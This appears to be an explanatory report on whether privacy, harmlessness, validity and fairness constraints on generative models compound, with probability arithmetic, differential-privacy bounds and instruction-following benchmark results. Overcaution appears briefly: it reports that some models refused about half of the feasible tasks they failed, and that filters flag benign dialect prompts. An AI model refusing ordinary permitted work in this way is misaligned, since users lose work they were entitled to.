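# Do Privacy, Harmlessness, Factual Validity and Fairness Requirements Compound in Generative Models?

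## What are the four requirements, and what would it mean for them to compound?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other content after training on many examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. People want such a model to protect those whose data it was trained on, avoid harm, say only what is true and treat groups fairly. Each of these is an output constraint, a requirement on the model's outputs or the process that produces them. Meeting any one of them usually makes the model less useful. Researchers mostly study the safeguards one at a time, as Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) complain in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, so the loss of usefulness from meeting several constraints together is much less clear than the loss from meeting any one.

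Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution. Given a prompt c, it assigns a probability p(r | c) to every possible response r and then draws one, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer one time and a bad one the next. A constraint could therefore apply to a single response, the whole distribution it was drawn from, or the training process that produced the distribution.

A medical assistant is a convenient running example because something close to one exists. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small American family practices. They did this to study privacy leaks, but suppose a clinic used a similar model to answer doctors' questions and write practice cases for students.

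### Validity and harmlessness: looking at one answer

Validity means that the output belongs to the set of correct outputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) split the plausible responses to each prompt into a valid set and an error set. The model's error rate is the total probability it puts on errors, averaged over prompts. If a doctor asks the assistant for the usual dose of an antibiotic, a pharmacist can tell which set the reply belongs to without seeing any other reply. "I don't know" counts as valid, so a model that gives this answer to every prompt has an error rate of zero. A result that makes validity look easy to achieve may therefore depend on the model declining to answer.

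Harmlessness means that the output is not in a set of outputs that somebody has judged harmful. This set differs from the set of factually invalid outputs. A wrong date for the discovery of insulin is invalid but hurts nobody, and an accurate account of how much insulin kills a person might cause harm.

A medical assistant that refuses to answer meets the validity requirement but often risks harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, using cases drawn from 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how far benefit outweighed harm. Following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test. A hypothetical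 adviser who recommended nothing scored worse than every system, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

A check can be difficult even when it needs only one answer. The specialists in that study mostly agreed with each other, and their ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points 95.5% of the time. Automated judges can agree much less. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of models for scoring medical answers, cites a measurement by Nasser in which different language models' absolute scores had an agreement of about 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the published evidence on harmlessness relies on some kind of automated judge.

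### Fairness: looking at many answers

An assistant asked for a practice case about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, might describe a Black woman with a cough. That case would be fine by itself, and a reader could detect bias only by looking at many cases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, recounts an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, made the patient Black 97% of the time. In newer evidence of the same problem, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models on the same kind of task and found that Baichuan was more likely than the other two to under-represent ethnic minorities.

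The formal version of this idea is representativeness. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, require that for every group A of interest

Pr[output belongs to A] ≈ share of A among the distinct training examples seen so far.

Their example is an image generator that is shown cats, dogs and rabbits in equal numbers and produces only cats. Every picture is of a valid animal, but the generator fails because its outputs are not representative. They allow the generator to produce invalid outputs for a while, provided it eventually stops, but require it to be representative at every step. This is because it can verify its own group shares but cannot always verify that an output is valid.

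Representativeness is a narrow notion of fairness. If the training notes under-represent rural patients, a perfectly representative assistant will reproduce the gap. It also does not cover unequal treatment of people who turn up with the same complaint. Omar and colleagues, whose work *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed only the social description of the patient. Over more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others with identical symptoms. Each recommendation might look defensible alone. And matching numbers would not be a full answer either, since appropriate criteria depend on the task, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.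 (A single answer can of course be unfair by itself, if it contains a slur, say. Most of the fairness literature is about patterns.)

### Privacy: comparing two training runs

Suppose the assistant correctly writes that a named patient has HIV. This could be a leak from her notes, or a guess from her age and medication list that the model would have made even if it had never seen her notes. The answer alone doesn't show which it is. To tell them apart, we need to know what the model would have said if her record had been different.

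Differential privacy turns the counterfactual into a definition. Let M be the randomised training process, and let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in exactly one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If the process has a 2% chance of yielding a model that names the patient's diagnosis when her note is in the data, changing the note can move that chance only to between about 1.8% and 2.2%. An approximate version adds a small slack δ (delta) to the right-hand side. For systems that keep producing output as new data arrive, *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to the entire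 stream of outputs, which is stricter than protecting each output separately.

The definition permits a model to remember information as long as no single record is responsible, which is roughly what one would want in medicine. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that medical models usefully recalled clinical guidelines, but that models they had fine-tuned on 10,000 hospital records also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information. If one document were altered, a model would still remember a guideline that appears in hundreds of others, but probably not a telephone number that appears only in that patient's record.

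Two consequences of the definition matter for combining constraints. The more convenient one is post-processing, which means that any later step that uses only the output of a private algorithm preserves the guarantee. To prove this for a fixed function f, note that f(M(X)) lands in a set T exactly when M(X) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into T, and the inequality already holds for every set of outputs. This is why, as *PFGuard* (2024) notes, data drawn from a private generator are also private. The clinic can therefore translate the assistant's answers, shorten them or screen them for harm without weakening the guarantee. The theorem does not cover a later step that uses the training data again, such as a screen that compares each answer with the patient files.

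Group privacy is less comfortable. Suppose n records change and not just one. Walk from the old dataset to the new one by altering a single record at a time. Each step can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, so n steps multiply it by at most e^(nε). In the medical corpus the average patient has about 14 notes, and if "record" means "note", the guarantee for a whole patient looks like this:

| ε per note | Largest factor, one note | Largest factor, patient with 14 notes |
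|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 2.72 | about 1.2 million |

The guarantee in the bottom row gives the patient essentially no protection. The slack, δ, grows too. By the formula in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), a δ of one in a million per note becomes about 0.7 for 14 notes at ε = 1. This matters in practice because doctors copy text from one note into the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. The remedy is to count all of a patient's notes as one record, which makes training more demanding.

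Researchers don't retrain a large model for each patient to see what changes, so they approximate the comparison. Ronaghi and colleagues matched patients in the training data with similar patients outside it and prompted the model about both. They scored how well its notes separated patients with a diagnosis from patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt gave only public facts such as age and occupation, the model scored no better on patients in its training data than on the matched patients. When the prompt gave a name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice, the model scored higher on the training patients by 0.22 on average and by 0.32 for HIV. This is good evidence of a leak from training. A gap of zero would be weaker evidence that nothing leaks, because untested prompts could still reveal a gap and the inequality has to hold for every possible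 result.

### The tools for meeting them

Developers have a handful of ways to impose these constraints, and they act at different points.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Preference training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or another model preferred when comparing answers. Unlearning changes a trained model and aims to stop it from revealing chosen knowledge or data, such as a recipe for a weapon or the notes of a patient who has withdrawn consent. Private training adds calibrated noise while the model learns, to limit any one record's influence on it.

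Steering alters a model's internal activations along a chosen direction while it generates text, without changing the trained weights. *TRACE* (2026), a recent example, checks for an obvious possible side effect by measuring how often the model refuses prompts whose original answers were already safe.

An output filter is a separate check on finished answers, so it suits constraints that a single answer can violate. Blocking any number of names in those answers cannot make an ordinary training run differentially private.

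Even a single constraint can make a model less helpful. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of 21 models, sampled several answers to each case and kept only the recommendations that appeared in a majority of them. This cut the rate at which models repeated a doctor's potentially fatal suggestion from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it kept only 73.1% of the helpful recommendations. Most clinics would probably accept that loss, but it comes from the harmlessness requirement alone.

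### Four possible answers

In an invented example, the clinic's assistant loses 10 of every 100 useful answers to a harm filter alone and 6 to private training alone. How many does it lose with both?

With both safeguards, the model may lose 16, the sum of the separate losses. It may lose only 11, because the two safeguards spoil many of the same answers, such as those about rare diseases. Or it may lose 25, perhaps because noise from private training degrades the model's knowledge of dangerous drug combinations and the filter has to become stricter to compensate. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, which is 0, −5 and +9 in these three cases. People use "compound" loosely for any growing total, but ten constraints that don't interact can still add up to make a model useless, and that problem needs a different fix from constraints that work against each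 other.

The remaining possibility is that the constraints are infeasible together, so that no output, or no algorithm, meets them all. This can happen even when each is easy to meet alone. Suppose that a single note records whether a patient is HIV-positive, and that the assistant must answer "yes" or "no" correctly at least 90% of the time. It must say "yes" with probability at least 0.9 if the note is positive, and at most 0.1 if the note is negative. These two datasets differ in one record, so privacy requires 0.9 ≤ e^ε · 0.1, which means ε must be at least ln 9, about 2.2. No training method can meet both requirements at ε = 1. If the assistant may abstain, giving no answer when no acceptable one exists, then both can be met, because it can decline every such question. But declining may not be acceptable for a doctor who needs the result before prescribing.

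Not every published "trade-off" measures an interaction in this sense. Meng and colleagues applied defences against one risk and measured the effect on others. Of their 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant shift, usually for the worse. These side effects of single safeguards make a positive interaction more likely, because someone must then repair the damage, but they do not measure the combined effect of two safeguards. *aiXamine* (2026) compares finished models and reports that safety trades off against utility, while privacy is largely unrelated to the other scores. Those models also differ in size, data and maker, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding privacy to an already safe model.

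## What does meeting constraints together cost if only probability is at work?

Suppose the clinic leaves its assistant's weights unchanged and uses rejection sampling, which means drawing answers and discarding those that fail a check until one passes. Because the model doesn't change, any extra draws needed to pass two checks instead of one come from probability alone. That makes rejection sampling a sensible baseline for the messier methods developers use in practice.

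### The cost of one constraint

For a fixed prompt, let p be the model's distribution over responses and A the set of acceptable responses, so p(A) is the pass rate. Rejection sampling produces a new distribution, p_A, which gives every response outside A a probability of zero and multiplies the probability of every response in A by 1/p(A). If one acceptable response is twice as likely as another under p, it is also twice as likely under p_A.

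Researchers usually measure how far a distribution q has moved from p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(r) · log [q(r) / p(r)],

where the sum runs over all responses r. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Now take any q that puts all its probability inside A. For responses in A, p(r) equals p(A) · p_A(r), and substituting this into the definition gives

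KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_A) − log p(A).

KL(q ‖ p_A) is never negative, and it is zero only when q is p_A. So any model restricted to A has a KL divergence of at least −log p(A) from the original model p, and rejection sampling achieves that minimum. The result is well known and appears even in work on other subjects. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), which is about storing uncertain readings of scanned text in a database, proves it in a few lines.

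Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that rejection sampling needs an average of 1/p(A) drafts for each accepted answer. The KL divergence, −log p(A), is therefore the logarithm of the expected number of drafts. If 80% of answers pass a check, the divergence is 0.223 nats, and each accepted answer takes 1.25 drafts on average. If one answer in a thousand passes, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

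KL divergence does not measure lost usefulness, though. If the discarded 20% of outputs are all dangerous, removing them loses nothing useful, but the divergence is still 0.223 nats.

### The cost of two

Let B be the set of responses that pass another check. Meeting both constraints costs at least −log p(A and B). Subtracting the two separate costs leaves the interaction:

interaction = log [ p(A) · p(B) / p(A and B) ].

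If the constraints fail independently, the interaction is zero and the costs add. The interaction is negative when the failures tend to fall on the same answers, because discarding one answer then removes two failures, and positive when they tend to fall on different answers. If no answer passes both checks, the constraints are infeasible together and the cost is infinite.

Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are valid and 80% are harmless. If validity and harmlessness are independent, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of answers pass both checks. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no answer fails both checks, to 80%, if every invalid answer is also harmful.

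| Joint pass rate | Cost (nats) | Interaction (nats) | Drafts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | −0.105 | 1.25 |
| 72% | 0.329 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 0.357 | +0.028 | 1.43 |

Here the worst case is barely worse than independence. But with two pass rates of 50%, the joint rate can range from 0 to 50%, and the interaction from −0.693 nats to infinity.

For any number of constraints, the joint pass rate is at most the lowest separate rate and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. Ten constraints with a 99% pass rate each must hold together at least 90% of the time, and would do so 90.4% of the time if they were independent. At 90% each, the joint rate under independence is only 35%, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. So if a model nearly always passes each check, the constraints cannot seriously conflict on the tested prompts. These bounds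 apply only if all the pass rates come from the same distribution of answers, and a model that receives two instructions may write differently from one that receives either alone.

### Hard prompts can look like cooperation

Everything so far concerns a single prompt, but benchmarks report averages over many, and this can be badly misleading.

In a hypothetical case, half of the clinic's prompts are routine and half are difficult. The assistant passes each of two checks 90% of the time on routine prompts and 10% of the time on difficult ones. On any given prompt, the checks fail independently. Each check has an average pass rate of 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a joint pass rate of 25%. The actual joint rate is 41%, the average of 81% on routine prompts and 1% on difficult ones.

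Passing one check does not help the assistant to pass the other. The average cost over prompts is 1.204 nats for each constraint and 2.408 nats for both, which is exactly the sum. But the analyst would calculate an interaction of −0.49 nats and might conclude otherwise.

The difference between 41% and 25% is the covariance of the two pass rates across prompts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The covariance is negative if the prompts that are easy for one check are hard for the other. The joint rate is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% on every prompt, and independent constraints appear to conflict. This might happen with a mix of questions about overdoses, where accuracy might be easy and harmlessness hard, and vague complaints, where harmlessness might be easy and accuracy hard.

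Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that the versions did not. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, traced the cause to inputs that are hard for every version.

Language models also meet constraints together more often than independence would predict. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this for all 14 models it tested and attributed it to shared task difficulty. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), models that passed about 41% of individual constraints met all eight together 5.7% of the time, while multiplying the individual pass rates would predict less than 0.1%. Neither result is evidence that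 meeting one constraint helps a model meet another.

A fairer test multiplies the pass rates within each task and then averages the results. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and got 70.48%, against an actual joint rate of 64.43%. With difficulty held fixed, combining the constraints lowered the pass rate by about six percentage points more than probability alone would.

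### Adding a constraint on proportions

Because representativeness applies to shares of the whole output, it needs a slightly different calculation.

Suppose the assistant writes practice cases about two groups of patients in equal numbers, and the clinic wants the numbers to stay equal. A harm filter passes 90% of the texts about group 1 and 70% of those about group 2. Out of 100 drafts, 45 about group 1 and 35 about group 2 pass. The overall pass rate is 80%, so the filtered distribution diverges from the original by 0.223 nats (−ln 0.8), and the mix of groups becomes 56/44.

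To restore the balance, the clinic can give each accepted text about group 2 a weight of 9/7 relative to one about group 1. The extra cost is the KL divergence of a 50/50 split from the filtered split of 56.25/43.75:

0.5 · log(0.5/0.5625) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.4375) ≈ 0.008 nats.

The total is 0.231 nats. The balance requirement would add nothing by itself, because the original mix was already even, so the whole 0.008 is interaction. The interaction is tiny here but grows quickly as the filter becomes more lopsided. If the filter passed only 10% of the texts about group 2, restoring balance would add 0.51 nats to the 0.69 from filtering. If it passed none of them, no weighting could restore balance.

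The number of drafts the clinic needs per text depends on how it rebalances. If it throws away surplus texts about group 1, it keeps 70 of every 100 drafts and needs 1.43 drafts per text. If it can request a case about a particular group and retry within that group until a draft passes, it needs 1.27. With the filter alone and no rebalancing, it needed 1.25.

Rebalancing has to come after filtering, because filtering a balanced mix unbalances it again. Reweighting doesn't undo the filtering, since a rejected text has a probability of zero and stays at zero under any weight. The clinic could instead compensate in advance by generating 44% of its drafts about group 1 and 56% about group 2, but it would have to know the filter's pass rate for each group and recalculate the split whenever somebody updated the filter.

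A skewed generator and a skewed filter can together produce a balanced result. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed a more general version of this for classifiers. Components that are fair in isolation need not make a fair system, and components that look unfair can sometimes make one. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) found that even a two-stage pipeline can be arbitrarily unfair, and that fairness requires some dependence between the designs of the stages. Both papers are mainly about treating similar individuals alike rather than about group proportions, but the lesson about designing the stages together applies to group proportions too.

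Real filters treat groups differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited filters for text-to-image systems by translating prompts into several dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.58% of benign prompts in Standard American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. An even mix of benign prompts in those two dialects would come out of the filter 60/40 in favor of Standard American English, and rebalancing it would take about 0.02 nats. However, the same filter flagged benign prompts in Jamaican English less often than those in Standard American English.

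The idea of handling both kinds of requirement in one calculation has been around for a while. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, called a requirement on every text "pointwise" and one on overall proportions "distributional". They looked for the distribution closest to the original model that met all the requirements at once. Apart from responses that the constraints rule out entirely, it has the form

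q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp[λ₁φ₁(r) + λ₂φ₂(r) + …],

where φᵢ(r) is 1 if text r has feature i and 0 otherwise, and λᵢ is the strength of the push towards that feature. The λs have to be found together. In the clinic's example, the push towards group 2 is zero without the filter and log(9/7), about 0.25, with it.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, now a very old model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, 28.8% were about women and 74.7% were about scientists. With business people in place of scientists, 37.7% were about women. The ideal distribution would have hit every target exactly, so these shortfalls come from the difficulty of training a model to match it and don't show that the two requirements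 are inherently harder to meet together.

### Training on several rewards at once

Drafting and discarding gets expensive when the pass rate is low, so developers usually train the model to behave better in the first place. A common method gives each response a reward and maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far, and a smaller β allows more drift. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is

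q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp[reward(r) / β].

If the reward is a sum, the exponential splits into a product:

exp[(reward₁ + reward₂) / β] = exp(reward₁ / β) · exp(reward₂ / β).

Training on both rewards therefore multiplies the separate reweightings. As an example, suppose β is set so that one point of reward makes a response ten times as likely relative to an unrewarded one, and validity and harmlessness each add one point. A response with both properties gets a weight of 100, a response with only one gets 10, and a response with neither gets 1. If validity and harmlessness are independent, each pass rate is the same as it would be after training on its own reward alone. Harmlessness, for example, rises from 80% to 97.6% with or without the validity reward.

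Soft rewards like these can hide a complete conflict between constraints. Suppose that half of the responses are valid but harmful and the other half are harmless but invalid. Either reward alone would raise its own pass rate from 50% to 91%. With both, every response gets the same weight of 10, which cancels out, so the model does not change. Its KL divergence from the original model is zero, and so is its joint pass rate. A hard filter would have revealed the conflict by rejecting every response.

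The common practice of averaging rewards also dilutes the effect of each one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models trained on separate rewards. It raises each model's probabilities to the power of that model's weight, with weights that sum to 1, and multiplies the results. Two equal weights turn each factor of 10 into √10, about 3.2, and harmlessness then reaches only 92.7%. Developers could mistake this dilution for a conflict between the objectives.

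Accepting a few failures makes a constraint much cheaper. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the minimum cost of raising a pass rate from a to μ as

μ · log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) · log[(1 − μ)/(1 − a)].

Going from 80% to 95% requires 0.094 nats, and going from 80% to 100% requires 0.223 nats, more than half of it for the last five percentage points.

These results are ideals that actual training may not achieve. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some models and some checks, no efficient model that writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time can match the filtered distribution. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

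Blocking forbidden words as the model writes does not avoid this problem. Suppose an answer begins with "Take" or "Ask" equally often, and a banned word follows "Take" 90% of the time and "Ask" 10% of the time. With rejection sampling, only 10% of accepted answers begin with "Take". With blocking, 50% still do, because the model has already written the first word when the banned word is blocked.

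Dymetman built a toy example of a worse failure. Of 27 possible three-symbol sequences, only the nine whose first and last symbols match are valid. He trained a simple model that predicted each symbol only from the previous one. Under strong pressure for validity, it put 99.3% of its probability on a single valid sequence, although the same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the filtered distribution. An assistant that collapsed this way would pass the validity check by writing one correct practice case over and over, but it would lose whatever balance between groups it had before. The baseline leaves out this collapse and training updates for one reward that undo progress on another.

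### Why privacy does not fit

This arithmetic doesn't apply to differential privacy, because there is no set of private responses to restrict the model to. In the example of the patient's HIV diagnosis, the answers alone don't show whether her notes influenced them. Two training processes could therefore produce models with identical pass rates even though only one of the processes is private.

A developer can still measure the KL divergence between a model trained with privacy noise and one trained without it. But no formula like −log p(A) predicts that divergence from the ordinary model's answers. The divergence depends on ε, the number of records and the training method.

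Rejection sampling can weaken a privacy guarantee if the guarantee covers only a single drawn answer. Redrawing until an answer is accepted changes the probability of an accepted answer r from p(r) to p(r)/p(A), where p(A) is the probability that a draw is accepted. Changing one record can raise p(r) by a factor of e^ε and lower p(A) by the same factor, so the ratio can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 0.1, the permitted factor grows from 1.105 to 1.221. A guarantee that covers the whole trained model avoids this, because every redraw is then post-processing.

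## How fast does success fall as explicit instructions are added?

Rejection sampling changes only the checking and leaves the model the same. But most people who want several things from a model ask for them in the prompt, where every added instruction changes what the model writes. Even without any interaction, a new instruction can lower the joint pass rate because it is one more thing to get wrong. It can also interact with the existing instructions by making the model worse at following them.

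*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on the same tasks while changing only the number of instructions. It used 216 writing tasks from IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. IFEval's prompts had at most three instructions each, but this experiment attached between one and ten compatible instructions to each task. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when it had one and 85% when it had ten, and it followed all ten together 21% of the time, according to the results quoted in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026).

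With ten instructions in the prompt, the model followed each one 85% of the time. Ten rates of 85% multiply to 20%, close to the observed 21% for following all ten, so the failures were almost independent. If each instruction had kept the 94% rate it had alone, the same multiplication would give 54%. The drop from 54% to 21% is due to interaction, because each instruction became harder to follow alongside nine others, even though no two of them contradicted each other.

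The measured pass rate depends greatly on how answers are checked. Harada and colleagues checked them with programs. When they used GPT-4o as the judge instead, the joint pass rate at ten instructions appeared to be 66%.

### Fifteen models and up to twelve constraints

In August 2026 Vasileva published a much larger test of the same kind, Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Fifteen models received writing tasks with one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types. In one example, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs made all 369,753 checks, and a model passed a task only if it met every constraint.

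With k constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate per constraint was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

so each added constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its value. Vasileva fitted this curve to tasks with up to eight constraints, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The joint pass rate fell much faster, losing about 31% of its value per constraint. It was 71% with one constraint, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5 did best, and its joint rate first dropped below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models this happened at three or fewer.

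Success at some constraints barely fell as others were added. Models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time overall, and with eight or more constraints their success rate was still 89% of what it was with that constraint alone. Success fell twice as fast for constraints on the overall shape of the text, such as an exact number of sentences or paragraphs, as for constraints on particular words and letters. The rate of decline seems to depend on whether the model has to keep track of something throughout the answer. When asked never to repeat a word, models passed only 28% of the time but had an average partial score of 79%, so they evidently understood the instruction and broke it somewhere in the answer. Across the 36 constraint types, a large gap between partial and full success predicted a fast decline better than the difficulty of the constraint alone did.

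### Is the joint pass rate a product?

Vasileva argues that success collapses because the chances of failing each constraint accumulate, not because the constraints interfere with one another. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva measured how strongly their failures correlated, comparing only tasks with the same number of constraints. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together. The few strong correlations had simple explanations. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. If failures are nearly independent, the rate of meeting all the constraints together should be roughly the product of the pass rates for each one.

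Yet at eight constraints the observed 5.7% is about 75 times the 0.08% that comes from multiplying the average rates.

Much of that gap is an artefact of averaging over models with very different pass rates. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of individual constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12.1%. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Differences between models therefore explain a factor of 20 in the gap, leaving a factor of nearly four unexplained.

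The weak correlation of 0.067 accounts for some of the rest, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which every pair has the same correlation, it raises the expected joint rate from 1.5% to 2.7%.

| Assumption about eight constraints | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, one average rate for all models | 0.08% |
| Independent, each model's own rate at eight constraints | 1.5% |
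| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between every pair | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |
| Independent, each model's own rate with a single constraint | 15% |

The remaining factor of two has to come from something that makes whole tasks easy or hard. A mix of easy and hard constraint types is not enough. If each task draws its constraints at random, the mix does not raise the average product, and drawing without repeats lowers it slightly. The draw was not perfectly random, because Vasileva discarded incompatible combinations, and this may have left some tasks with mostly easy constraints. Some responses also failed as a whole. About 27% of DeepSeek's responses lacked the tags that marked the final answer, so the checker also scored its working notes and nearly all the constraints failed together. The average correlation understates such cases, since Vasileva took the median across models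 for each pair.

Giving three of the models five tries per task raised their joint pass rates by at most 22 to 24 points. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have risen by 51 to 54 points. A model that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, which also suggests that failure depends more on the difficulty of the task than on chance.

Vasileva's own comparison also puts the observed rate about four points above the independence baseline at eight constraints. However, it shows a 26-point advantage at one constraint, where the joint and separate rates are the same. The baseline apparently uses pass rates averaged over tasks with different numbers of constraints, so the advantage at small numbers of constraints is not evidence of whether constraints interact.

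"Roughly a product" thus describes the shape of the decline fairly well, but it is a poor way to calculate the level. The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that constraints only accumulate. If every constraint had kept the pass rate it had alone, the models would have met all eight 15% of the time on average, but they did so only 5.7% of the time. Correlations cannot show this loss, because failures can remain perfectly uncorrelated even if seven extra constraints make every constraint harder by the same amount.

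GPT-5.5's results show both effects without any averaging over models. It met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. At that rate, with independent failures, it would have met all constraints 91% of the time with six and 89% with seven. Its actual joint rate was at least 50% with six and below 50% with seven. With six constraints, its pass rate per constraint was 85.8%, which would give a joint rate of only 40% if failures were independent. Its failures therefore tended to fall in the same responses, which raised the joint rate, but it also failed each constraint more often, which lowered the joint rate by more.

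Some of the extra failures have little to do with handling several constraints at once. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and with a higher limit, DeepSeek's joint rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible tasks they failed. But Llama 3.1 405B always used the answer tags and almost never refused, and its pass rate per constraint still fell from 62.4% with one constraint to 43.0% with eight.

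### ComplexIF and tasks that are hard for everything

In ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, the user makes a request and then adds as many as three format constraints over the next four to ten turns. The final answer must satisfy all of them. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these 1,245 tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

The average joint pass rate was 33.4% on tasks that had a single constraint, 20.5% on those that had two, and only 12.5% on those that had three. If failures were independent, the rate would have been 3.0 points lower on average with two constraints and 6.0 points lower with three, so the models met all three constraints about twice as often as independence would predict.

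Xu and colleagues' other results fit their explanation that some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet. Of the 1,168 tasks they analysed most closely, all 14 models failed 36% and all 14 passed 4%. The 12 models other than the two Geminis kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate at three constraints, whether they started at 16% or at 41%. If the pass rates for each constraint simply multiplied, weak models would lose a much larger share than strong ones. Qwen3 32B passed 16.4% of the single-constraint tasks, so its expected pass rate at three constraints would be 0.4% (0.164 cubed), but it passed 4.2%.

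Here the pass rate per constraint did not fall as constraints were added. It was 33.4% with one, 40.1% with two and about 38% with three. These rates are not a like-for-like comparison, so they may not contradict the evidence that constraints make each other harder. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy all its constraints within eight tries. Tasks with three difficult constraints rarely pass that test, so the constraints in the larger tasks are probably easier. Even a modest change in the mix of easy and difficult constraints could hide the expected drop, since the average loss from one constraint to three is only about 11 points in Vasileva's data.

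Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models met constraints from the first turn as often as recent ones, so forgetting does not explain the drop in success, at least within ten turns.

### Load without shared text

Even compatible instructions can be harder to follow together because they constrain the same text. A fixed word count leaves less room for required phrases, and short lines leave less room for descriptive variable names. Kutomanov points to a striking case in Harada and colleagues' coding tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when it had five others. We can't tell from such data how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the task becoming harder.

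Kutomanov therefore designed instructions that cannot interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless list of words and a set of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Each rule concerns a different word, no replacement triggers another rule, and a program can determine the correct word for every position. Any decline in success is then due to the load on the model.

The only model tested was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Over 642,430 replacements, it could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, that capacity halved to 18 or 19 rules. If 37 rules each apply once and succeed independently 95% of the time, the whole answer is correct only 15% of the time.

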